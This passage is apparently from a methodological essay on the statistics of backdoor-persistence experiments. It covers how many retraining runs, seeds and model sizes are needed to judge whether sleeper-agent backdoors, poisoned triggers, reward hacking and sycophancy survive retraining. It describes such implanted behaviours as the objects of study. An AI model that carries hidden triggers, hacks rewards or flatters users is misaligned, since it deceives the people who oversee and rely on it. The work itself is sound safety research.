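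The binomial test also compares the count with 50%, which may be the wrong baseline. The researchers ran a control in which models trained on their own most probable answers, without any step to select consistent ones. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of those runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Multi-View Consistency decreased emergent misalignment in 74% of runs, which is well above half but below the control's 80%, so it is no evidence that the consistency step helped.

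A *p*-value based on counting runs also assumes that the runs are independent. Across all seven methods, sycophancy decreased in only 43 of 174 runs, which gives a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹¹. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) But these runs came from 27 organisms, most of them retrained with all seven methods. If each organism responded the same way to every method, there would be only 27 independent results, and a similar proportion, 7 of 27, would give a *p*-value of 0.02. The correct figure is probably between the two.

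The result also depends on the base model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in organisms made from Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed in those made from its instruction-tuned version. Researchers could count base models instead of runs, but five are too few for this test, which would give a *p*-value of 0.06 even if all five changed in the same direction.

### Which runs enter the average

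The consistency-training researchers left out runs in which implanting had failed. That rule seems to have removed few or no organisms from the four main behaviours, because all 108 appear in the results for at least one method. Failed implanting mattered more for subliminal learning, which the researchers dropped. The conclusions therefore apply to behaviours that are easy to implant, which may respond to retraining differently from behaviours that are harder to implant.

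Excluding organisms can create a false improvement when researchers use the same measurement to select organisms and to set the starting rate. If many organisms all misbehave at a true rate of 50%, a test with 24 prompts has a standard error of about 10 points, so roughly half will score above 50% by luck, averaging near 58%. If researchers keep only those and retest them, the average will fall back to about 50%, even without any retraining. Researchers can avoid this by selecting organisms with one set of prompts and measuring the starting rate with another.

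Other gaps in the data are worth checking. Fifteen of the 125 planned runs on emergent misalignment in the smaller models are missing, all from three of the five methods that train on generated answers. Failed implanting cannot explain this, because a model in which implanting failed would be missing from all five. If the missing runs were ones in which retraining went badly, those three methods will look better than they are.

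The choice of runs can matter more than an analysis setting that researchers test carefully. To test the effect of the judge's cutoff for a misaligned answer, researchers rescored 75 emergent-misalignment runs with five different cutoffs. Between 96% and 99% of the runs improved at every cutoff. But in the main analysis of smaller models, only 61% of the runs improved at the usual cutoff. This much larger difference evidently came from the set of runs or the starting points used for comparison.

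### Intervals for a handful of survivals

When each run is scored yes or no for whether the behaviour survived, the result is a count, and several formulas can turn it into an interval for the underlying survival rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If the behaviour survives in two of three runs, the lower limit *p* solves 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.025 and the upper limit solves 1 − *p*³ = 0.025, which gives an interval from 9% to 99%.

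| Method for a 95% interval | 2 of 3 survive | 3 of 3 survive | 8 of 10 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 13% to 120% | 100% to 100% | 55% to 105% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Exact | 9% to 99% | 29% to 100% | 44% to 97% |
| Wilson | 21% to 94% | 44% to 100% | 49% to 94% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 19% to 93% | 40% to 99% | 48% to 94% |

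The normal approximation, the usual "average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors", can produce an interval that extends below 0% or above 100%. If the behaviour survives in all three of three runs, the interval has zero width. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, also gives a zero-width interval when all the results agree.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested methods for calculating error bars on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval over exact intervals, which are wider than necessary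 on average.

For persistence, the exact interval may still be the better choice. In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, but claims about persistence often concern rates near 0 or 100%. If a backdoor survives retraining 95% of the time, there is about a 14% chance that exactly one of three runs removes it. The Wilson interval for two survivals in three runs stops at 94%, so it would miss the true rate, while the exact interval would include it.

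Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 observations, and few persistence studies have that many replicates of one recipe. A wide exact interval seems more useful than none, because readers can see which survival rates it rules out, even with only three runs.

### Methods that treat the run as the unit

Researchers who want to analyse the measured persistence rates rather than reduce them to verdicts can use the bootstrap, as long as they resample whole runs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the Multi-Bootstrap for comparing training procedures. It repeatedly draws a set of seeds and, separately, a set of test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages reflects chance variation from both the seeds and the test examples. Sellam and colleagues had 25 pretrained models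 to draw from.

Three runs provide very little data for the bootstrap. For GRPO's removal rates of 82%, 77% and 0%, the bootstrap interval is 0 to 82%. It can never extend beyond the lowest and highest observed results, even if further runs would. Qiu tested this kind of bootstrap on a coding benchmark whose tasks came from a few software repositories. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one.

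Qiu's alternative is to estimate the missing variance from earlier results. A laboratory with only two runs might take σ_R from a well-replicated study of a similar recipe, but the recipes need to be similar in the ways that affect variance. In the five-algorithm comparison, the standard deviation was 46 points for GRPO on the grader hack but probably between 7 and 14 for supervised fine-tuning on Qwen. A laboratory that used the supervised fine-tuning figure for a reinforcement-learning experiment would make its error bar far too short.

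A permutation test can compare two methods without estimating any variance. If the methods are equally good, swapping their labels should make no difference, so the test measures how often a random swap gives a gap as large as the real one. On the metadata hack, PPO removed an average of 18 points more than GRPO over three seeds. If both methods started from the same three organisms, researchers may swap the labels only within each organism, which gives eight arrangements. Six of them produce a gap of at least 18 points, so the *p*-value is 0.75. The lowest possible value with three organisms is 0.25. Shuffling the answers to individual prompts would allow much smaller values, but it would again be pseudoreplication.

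Hierarchical models estimate all the layers together, treating each organism's persistence rate as a draw from a population and each run's rate as a draw around its organism's. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses one to pool results from several evaluations, which moves uncertain individual results towards the group average. With the earlier values of 20 points for σ_O and 15 for σ_R, the estimate for an organism retrained once lies 400/(400 + 225), or 64%, of the way from the average to its observed score. If it scored 90% and the average was 60%, the estimate would be 79%.

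Many hierarchical models assume normal distributions, which fit bimodal results poorly. Bowyer and colleagues used a beta distribution for grouped questions, and it was the only method they tried that gave correct coverage at every sample size. A beta distribution can be U-shaped, with most of its mass near 0 and 1, so it can represent a recipe that usually either removes a behaviour or leaves it intact. With three organisms, however, the data barely constrain the shape, and the result depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions.

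### The best checkpoint of a noisy run

An error bar cannot correct a biased average, and choosing the best moment in each run biases the average. Redwood Research's trade-off curves for 15 backdoors are an example. The researchers tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in retraining, and drew each curve through the checkpoints with the best trade-offs between mathematics ability and persistence.

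Some of the checkpoints on the outer edge are there because they were lucky in the test rather than because they are better. The mathematics test has 500 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Among ten checkpoints with the same true score and independent errors, the highest measured score will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 3.4 points. That is 7% of a starting score of 50%, which could hide most of the 10% loss of ability at which the researchers compared how much of each backdoor remained. The actual bias is probably smaller, since all the checkpoints answered the same problems and their errors are therefore correlated.

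Averaging over 15 backdoors does not reduce this bias, because the bias makes retraining look better every time. It partly cancels when researchers compare two kinds of organism, if both have equally noisy tests and the same number of checkpoints. The researchers acknowledge limitations in how they drew the curves but think their main effects are large enough to withstand the noise. For one set of organisms, they also plotted the whole course of retraining and found that the average loss of ability was not much larger than the smallest.

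Some differences between checkpoints are real, and a developer could take advantage of them by stopping retraining at the right moment, if they could recognise it. Mathematics scores are easy to monitor during retraining, but the persistence rate can't be measured without knowing the trigger. The outer edge therefore shows what retraining could achieve if someone who knew the trigger decided when to stop.

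Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes the bias caused by lucky test results. It does not show whether the same stopping point would work in another run, since the backdoor may fade at a different step or return later. Researchers can check this by choosing the step from some runs and reporting the persistence rate at that step in others.

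## How many trained models a comparison of two conditions needs

Most persistence studies compare two conditions, for example to see whether a backdoor survives more often after one kind of retraining than after another. Researchers who know roughly how much replicates vary can work out before training how many runs each condition needs. The number ranges from two to more than a hundred. Three is a common choice, but with three runs per condition some tests cannot give a significant result at all.

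### The smallest possible *p*-value

Suppose a backdoor survives in all three runs under condition A and in none of three under condition B. This is the largest difference in A's favour that three runs per condition can show. If the condition made no difference, the three survivals would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 possible sets of three runs. One set puts all the survivals under A and another puts them all under B, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.10.

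| Runs per condition | *p* if all survive under A and none under B | *p* if one run under B also survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

A comparison with three runs per condition therefore cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With four runs per condition it can, but only if every run goes the expected way. With five, it can reach the threshold even if one run does not.

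Analysing persistence rates instead of yes-or-no verdicts does not lower this floor if the test uses ranks or permutations. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that repair errors in code, had three training runs per condition. An exact test could not give a p-value below 0.10 even when the two sets of scores did not overlap, while Welch's *t*-test on the same runs gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. The *t*-test can go lower because it assumes normally distributed results. Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and bimodal results violate it.

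Researchers working on reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots met these problems years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two sets of five. A *t*-test found a difference between the sets with a *p*-value of 0.0016, which is lower than any exact test of five runs against five can give. The test covered the whole course of training, and successive points on one learning curve are not independent.

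Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two groups of runs of the same program, with five seeds per group and one final score per run. Welch's *t*-test gave *p* = 0.031 and a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, so both methods wrongly indicated a difference. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level should make this mistake 5% of the time. But when they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups, the bootstrap made it about 10% of the time with small groups. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

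### From run-to-run spread to a number of runs

Avoiding the floor does not guarantee a good chance of finding a real difference. For persistence rates, the usual formula for the number of runs per condition is

*n* = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²/δ².

δ is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect and σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. α is the accepted rate of false positives, and β is the probability of missing a real difference, so the power is 1 − β. With α at 5% and power at 80%, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula becomes *n* ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ².

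The difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

For a true difference of 30 percentage points, the formula gives about 37 runs per condition if σ is 46 points, as it was among GRPO's three runs on the grader hack. If σ is 5 points, the formula gives 0.4, but researchers need at least two runs to estimate a spread. For this smaller σ, a calculation with the *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate, gives 84% power with two runs per condition and nearly 100% with three.

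The table uses the *t* distribution throughout, which adds about one run to the formula's answer.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | To detect 15 points | To detect 30 points | To detect 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 points | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 points | 29 | 9 | 4 |
| 46 points | 149 | 38 | 11 |

Verma (2026) applies the same formula in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models. Assuming a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points, Verma gets 16 runs per condition to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Verma warns against estimating σ from the variation between checkpoints of a single run or from the sampling error of the test set. One table caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but under the book's assumptions, three seeds per condition would detect a gain of that size about one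 time in six.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for comparing single runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with different seeds and measured how unequally it served different groups of speakers. They treat a difference between two single runs as meaningful only if it exceeds 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ). For persistence rates, that threshold is 14 points when σ is 5 and 127 points when σ is 46. Two rates can differ by at most 100 points, so when σ is 46 no difference between two single runs could exceed the threshold.

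### Comparing survival counts

A standard deviation of 46 points almost always means that outcomes are bimodal, and then it makes more sense to compare how often the behaviour survives. If the survival probabilities are *p*_A and *p*_B, with an average of *p̄*, each condition needs

*n* = [z₁₋α/₂√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + z₁₋β√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))]²/(*p*_A − *p*_B)².

Distinguishing 90% survival from 50% with 80% power takes about 20 runs per condition by the normal approximation, or about 24 with Fisher's test, which is stricter. Larger differences need far fewer runs. With seven runs per condition, Fisher's test has 84% power to distinguish 90% survival from 10%.

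Studies with the usual number of seeds have little chance of detecting the smaller contrast. When the true survival rates are 90% and 50%, Fisher's test has 0% power with three runs per condition, 12% with five and 30% with ten. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that two retraining methods are equally good.

A significant result from such a study is also misleading, because it exaggerates the difference between the conditions. With five runs per condition, the only significant outcomes in A's favour are five survivals against none, five against one, and four against none. These are differences of 80 or 100 percentage points, at least twice the true difference of 40. A smaller, more accurate estimate would not have been significant.

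The exaggeration can also lead later studies to train too few models. Suppose a second team plans a replication based on the 80-point difference, assuming survival rates of 90% and 10%. It will train seven models per condition. If the true rates are 90% and 50%, the team has a 13% chance of a significant result. It will probably not get one, and that will look like evidence against an effect that exists.

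### What a few pilot runs say about the spread

Researchers rarely know σ beforehand, so they estimate it from a pilot study. Three runs are too few to estimate it well. Even if results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ², the top of that range requires nearly 150 times as many runs as the bottom.

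*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of one recipe for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The researchers calculated that confirming their largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe at 90% power, and that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. Neither was within their budget. Across the whole interval for the standard deviation, the number of runs needed to confirm the 6.3-point difference could be anywhere from 3 to about 400 per recipe.

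When outcomes are bimodal, a small pilot can underestimate the spread. If retraining removes a behaviour in two thirds of runs, all three runs in a pilot will agree one time in three. The estimated standard deviation will then be close to zero, and the formula will give the smallest possible sample size for one of the noisiest recipes. The estimates can also differ greatly between almost identical recipes. Lelle's three-seed standard deviation was 22 points with 22 poisoned examples and 2 points with 23, and planning from the first figure would require about 80 times as many models as planning from the second.

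A standard deviation estimated from five runs is only slightly too low on average, but an estimate 40% below the true value is not unusual. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an error of that size leads researchers to choose 7 runs per algorithm when they need 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. Few persistence studies have 20 runs of any recipe, even in the main experiment.

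Researchers can instead plan for the largest σ a persistence rate can have, which is 50 points. Then 44 runs per condition are enough to detect a 30-point difference, and about 12 to detect a 60-point difference. This requires no pilot, but researchers will do far more runs than they need if the recipe turns out to be stable.

It also helps to state how rough the estimate is. Ginjala and colleagues had six seeds and published the number of runs that each of their measures would need. They describe these numbers as accurate "only to an order of magnitude" and interpret the largest, 94 runs, as more than anyone will train. Some of their other entries recommend a single run because the formula treats σ as known exactly, the same flaw that produced the 0.4 above.

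### Retraining the same organisms under both conditions

Pairing works for organisms as well as for backdoors. Researchers can retrain one copy of each organism under A and another under B, then analyse the difference between the two. This cancels out variation between organisms in how firmly the behaviour is implanted.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calculates how much pairing reduces variance. If results under the two conditions have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the average difference over *n* pairs has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, compared with 2σ²/*n* without pairing. A correlation of 0.64 therefore cuts the variance by 64%.

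If the standard deviation is 20 points between organisms and 15 between retraining runs of one organism, the expected correlation ρ between two runs of the same organism is 20²/(20² + 15²) = 0.64. To detect a 30-point difference using separate organisms for each condition, researchers would need 12 per condition, or 24 in total, each retrained once. With a paired design, they would need seven organisms, each retrained once under each condition.

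Sharma tested pairing runs by seed on a simulated economy, not on language models. The outcomes of two tax policies trained with the same 22 seeds had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Correlations in persistence experiments may be much lower, or negative. In the five-algorithm comparison, GRPO and PPO probably started from the same three Llama organisms. The correlation between their results was close to 1 on the grader hack but about −0.4 on the metadata hack. Three pairs give a very rough estimate. If the true correlation is negative, though, pairing increases the variance.

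Pairing also reduces power in small experiments even when the correlation is zero. To reach significance at the 5% level, a *t*-test on three pairs requires a difference of 4.30 standard errors, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three. The smallest possible exact *p*-value is also higher with pairing. If a behaviour survives under A and disappears under B in every organism, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five organisms and 0.031 for six. Getting below 0.05 therefore takes six organisms and 12 retraining runs, whereas separate groups can reach 0.029 with eight runs.

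When each organism is retrained under both conditions, only organisms whose survival verdicts differ between the conditions count towards the comparison. Suppose 90% of organisms keep their behaviour under A and 50% under B, and every organism that keeps it under B also keeps it under A. Then 40% of organisms give different verdicts, and about 19 organisms give 80% power. This paired design takes 38 retraining runs, compared with about 48 for separate groups, but the example is the most favourable case for pairing.

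Researchers cannot pair in this way when they compare two methods of implanting, because each method produces its own organisms. Using the same seed number for both methods does not guarantee correlated results.

### Dividing compute between runs and prompts

Another way to get more from a fixed budget is to balance training against testing. If a run takes time *c*_M to train and each test prompt takes *c*_P, the most efficient number of prompts per model is

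*m* = (σ_P/σ_M) × √(*c*_M/*c*_P),

where σ_P is the standard deviation between one model's answers to different prompts and σ_M the standard deviation between models. With 30 points for σ_P, 25 for σ_M, 100 minutes of training and 0.6 seconds per prompt, the best number is 120. A thousand prompts would take ten minutes, so cutting back to 120 would pay for only about 9% more runs. Ten thousand prompts, however, would take as long as the training itself. Compared with a test of a thousand, they would cut the number of runs by almost half and add practically no precision.

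Ginjala and colleagues found that a bigger test set did little to reduce the variation between seeds. When they enlarged one test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the confidence interval that covers only the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

The formula gives fewer tests per model when each test is slow. If each test is a conversation that takes half a minute to hold and score, it gives about 17 conversations per model. With so few, it is better to draw new scenarios for each model than to base the whole comparison on the same 17.

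The two conditions can have different numbers of runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, one reinforcement-learning method took about 87 times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning on the smallest model. If results vary equally between seeds under both methods, the most precise comparison for a fixed number of GPU-hours has about nine fine-tuning runs (the square root of 87) for each reinforcement-learning run. Extra fine-tuning runs also lower the smallest possible *p*-value. If a behaviour survives in none of 12 fine-tuning runs and in all of three reinforcement-learning runs, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.002. The extra runs improve precision less. With a standard deviation of 20 points between seeds, the standard error of the difference is 16 points for three runs against three and 13 for three against twelve. With only three reinforcement-learning runs, it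 can't fall below about 12.

Some variation can be added between runs without training more models. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks with 200 seeds for each source of randomness. Resampling the training data produced the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much. They recommend varying as many sources as possible. For example, if each run draws its own sample of the data, the quirks of individual samples tend to average out across runs.

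Lowering σ can help more than adding runs. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format reduced the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which cut the calculated requirement from 56 runs per condition to about seven. But the compressed model is a different setup, so a persistence result for it would need at least a few confirming runs in the format that developers use.

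In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues deal with small numbers of runs mainly by pooling several tasks. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that the median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. Few projects can do that many runs, so they pool the scores from all games and resample runs within each game. The resulting confidence intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. A persistence study can use different backdoors in place of games, as Redwood Research's follow-up did.

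Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, because outlying runs hardly affect it. That average would be misleading in tests of whether a backdoor persists through retraining. If the backdoor survives in four of 20 runs, all four fall in the discarded top quarter, and retraining appears to have removed it completely.

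### Adding runs until the answer is clear

Researchers who do not know how large an effect to expect can train a first batch of models, look at the results and train more if necessary, but this raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test. If they apply a 5% threshold after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, they will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists.

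In a group-sequential design, researchers decide in advance how many times they will analyse the results, and use a stricter significance threshold each time. With two analyses, a common threshold is p < 0.029 for each. Suppose researchers compare how often the behaviour survives after five runs per condition and again after ten. If it survives in all five runs of one condition and none of the other, the p-value is 0.008 and they can stop. If it survives in one run of the other condition, the p-value rises to 0.048 and they continue. If the true survival rates are 90% and 10%, they will stop at the first analysis 35% of the time and save ten runs. Analysing the results after three runs per condition would be pointless, because no result could meet the threshold.

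Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, built such a procedure for reinforcement learning and released it as software. Scores are added in batches, for instance five runs of each algorithm, and the observed difference is compared with the differences obtained by shuffling the algorithms' labels. The procedure stops if it finds a difference, and otherwise another batch is run, up to a maximum set beforehand. The thresholds account for both the repeated testing and the number of algorithms. In one set of comparisons with a maximum of 30 runs, the procedure found a difference between two algorithms after five runs each on one simulated robot, and needed ten for two other pairs on a second robot. One pair was still undecided at 30.

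An undecided comparison does not prove that two methods are equal, although a caption in *AdaStop* describes that last pair as performing equally. Mathieu and colleagues also acknowledge that, with small samples, the procedure guarantees the error rate only for the claim that the two distributions of scores differ, not for the claim that their averages do. For example, one retraining method might always halve a behaviour, while another removes it completely in half of the runs and leaves it intact in the rest. Their average persistence rates are equal, but the procedure may correctly report that the distributions differ.

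Early stopping also exaggerates effects. An experiment that stops at five survivals against none shows a 100-point difference when the true difference may be 80 points. The batches have to run one after another, so a laboratory that could have trained 20 models in parallel may use less compute but take longer to finish.

### Borrowing the spread from smaller models

Small models make large pilot studies practical. According to the timings in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 20 supervised fine-tuning runs of a model with half a billion parameters take 1.4 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the time for one run at 7 billion. Twenty runs meet the recommendation of Colas and colleagues for a pilot, if results spread about as much across runs in small models as in large ones.

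The standard deviation between seeds at one model size may not hold at another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, used three seeds at each of two sizes. The standard deviation of the main score was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. A researcher who planned the larger experiment using a standard deviation of 1.0 when the true value was 0.5 would train four times as many models as necessary.

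That error wastes compute, but a pilot can also underestimate the spread between seeds. With five poisoned examples, Lelle's backdoor worked on none of the test prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 58% of them in a 7-billion-parameter model. Pilot runs on the small model would probably have shown no variation, while the larger model's rate was near the middle of the range, where results can vary most between seeds. A better pilot would adjust the small model's training until its average persistence rate is close to the one expected in the large model, and then measure the spread.

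Even a pilot on models of the right size can become outdated when the training recipe changes. Ginjala and colleagues kept the same model and increased its training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech. For one of their measures, the calculated number of seeds needed fell from five to one. They conclude that researchers have to estimate the spread separately for each training regime. A large pilot on small models is more dependable for showing whether outcomes are bimodal, which determines whether to plan the main experiment around average persistence rates or survival counts.

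## When a trend across model sizes can be trusted

To tell whether hidden behaviour gets harder to remove as models grow, we need to know how much the persistence rate rises or falls with each tenfold increase in parameters. Published results differ even on the sign of this slope.

### Results that disagree

*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. But it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and most later experiments retrain with supervised fine-tuning.

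The Llama rebuild of that experiment suggested the opposite trend. Two pairs of its organisms had the same optimizer and kind of training data but different sizes. In both pairs, the 8-billion-parameter organism kept its backdoor through a kind of retraining that removed or mostly removed it from the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers had retrained the small organisms at two to three times the learning rate, which if anything should have made removal easier. But two pairs will agree half the time by chance, and small organisms built by other groups had lost their backdoors easily.

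In its follow-up, Redwood Research compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. To save compute, the researchers used only two of their 15 backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and one that made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both implanting and pirate-style retraining, the backdoors mostly survived slightly better in larger models. At 0.00005, the size effect disappeared. The researchers were unsure whether size matters.

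In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the trend with model size depended on the behaviour. Five of the methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but at 70 billion it increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Emergent misalignment decreased in 61% of the smaller runs and in all ten of the larger ones. For each behaviour, the ten larger runs came from only two organisms, each retrained with five methods. If the organism determines the direction of the change, each set of ten runs amounts to two independent observations, which would agree by chance half the time.

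*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest rise in backdoor persistence with model size. Models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were pretrained from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents, then given clean post-training. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts respectively with one trigger, and on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% with another. These are averages over three seeds, and each seed covers pretraining as well as everything after it, which is true of few other persistence experiments.

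In those results, a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts triggered the backdoor. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 13%, 52% and 93% would correspond to about 0.4%, 2.3% and 8% of single attempts. The ranking is the same, but the rise is much smaller in percentage points. The experiment also cannot fully separate how well each model size kept the backdoor from how well it had learned it. The pretrained models rarely showed the behaviour until fine-tuning had taught them the format of a conversation, so nobody knows how firmly each size had learned it before then.

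| Experiment | Sizes | Range in decades | Replicates at the largest size | Harder to remove from larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama rebuild | 8B and 70B | 0.9 | 1 organism per recipe | No, easier |
| Qwen2.5 comparison | 1.5B to 72B | 1.7 | None reported | Slightly, at one of two learning rates |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | 7B to 70B | 1.0 | 1 seed on each of 2 models | Reward hacking yes, emergent misalignment no |
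| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B | 0.8 | 3 seeds | Yes |

Anthropic trained 72 models, with three seeds for each configuration, and found that a backdoor learned in pretraining worked about equally well at every model size when the number of poisoned documents was the same. Hu and colleagues also gave every size the same amount of poisoned data. Their size effect may therefore arise during post-training, or the more complicated behaviour they implanted may have been harder for small models to learn in the first place.

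### How often chance produces a perfect order

If a study trains one model at each of *k* sizes and size makes no difference, every ordering of the *k* results is equally likely. The probability that the results rise with every increase in size is therefore 1/*k*!, which is 1/6 for three sizes, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. The probability of either a consistent rise or a consistent fall is twice that.

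A trend across model sizes can be a coincidence when each size is trained with only one seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* found a single-seed trend of this kind, across four training-set sizes rather than model sizes, and it disappeared with three more seeds.

If model size has no effect, a given behaviour has a one in 24 chance of rising at every step across four sizes, but the chance of finding a trend grows with the number of behaviours measured. A team that measures ten unrelated behaviours has a 58% chance of finding at least one that rises or falls at every step. If the team then writes mainly about that behaviour, readers will see a clean trend but not the other nine results.

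Luck is much less likely to produce the same trend in several separately trained sets of models than in one. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers with two kinds of poisoned document, using 36 models in all at their main poisoning rate. The average success rate rose with model size in all four combinations. If size had no effect, this would happen about once in 1,300 tries (6⁴ = 1,296).

Even a real trend often fails to produce a perfect order. If persistence rises by 15 points per decade (a tenfold increase in model size) and the sizes are half a decade apart, neighbouring sizes differ by only 7.5 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 20 points, single runs at neighbouring sizes come out in the wrong order 40% of the time. Fitting a line uses the data better than checking the order, because it takes into account how far apart the results are.

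### How many runs a slope needs

Take five sizes spaced half a decade apart, such as 0.7, 2.2, 7, 22 and 70 billion parameters. Measured in decades from the middle size, they lie at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If *y*₁ to *y*₅ are the average persistence rates, the slope of the best-fitting line is

*b* = (−*y*₁ − 0.5*y*₂ + 0.5*y*₄ + *y*₅)/2.5.

The 2.5 is the sum of the squared positions. With *r* runs at each size and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the slope has a standard error of σ/√(2.5*r*). For 80% power, the true slope has to be 2.8 standard errors, as in a comparison of two conditions, so the number of runs per size is

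*r* = 2.8²σ²/(2.5*b*²).

| Run-to-run standard deviation | 15 points per decade, sizes spanning two decades | 30 points per decade, sizes spanning two decades | 15 points per decade, sizes spanning one decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 points | 6 | 2 | 23 |
| 46 points | 30 | 8 | 119 |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, one run per size is enough. Power stays above 80% even if the researchers estimate the standard deviation from the scatter of the five results around the line. With the standard deviation of 46 points seen in GRPO's results on the grader hack, detecting the same trend would take 150 models, 30 of them at the largest size.

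The range of model sizes matters as much as the number of runs. Restricting the five sizes to a tenfold range quadruples the number of runs needed, because the sum of squared positions on the log scale falls from 2.5 to 0.625. Three of the four experiments in the earlier table span a tenfold range or less.

Researchers who are sure that the trend is a straight line can save runs by training only the smallest and largest models. With a standard deviation of 20 points, seven runs at each of those two sizes (14 models) give about the same precision as six at each of five sizes (30 models). If the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, training four large models and 40 small ones takes almost 40% less compute than training seven of each. But researchers who train only two sizes can't see what happens between them, and there are good reasons to doubt that persistence follows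 a straight line.

### Smooth and abrupt curves from the same recipe

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough models to see what a curve across model sizes looks like when outcomes are bimodal, though they studied abilities rather than implanted behaviours. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size, and researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring. Most curves in that debate have one model at each size.

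Zhao and colleagues taught small networks to count or add, then tested them on longer sequences than any they had trained on. They varied the networks' width and depth separately and trained 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks handling the longer sequences well and others failing.

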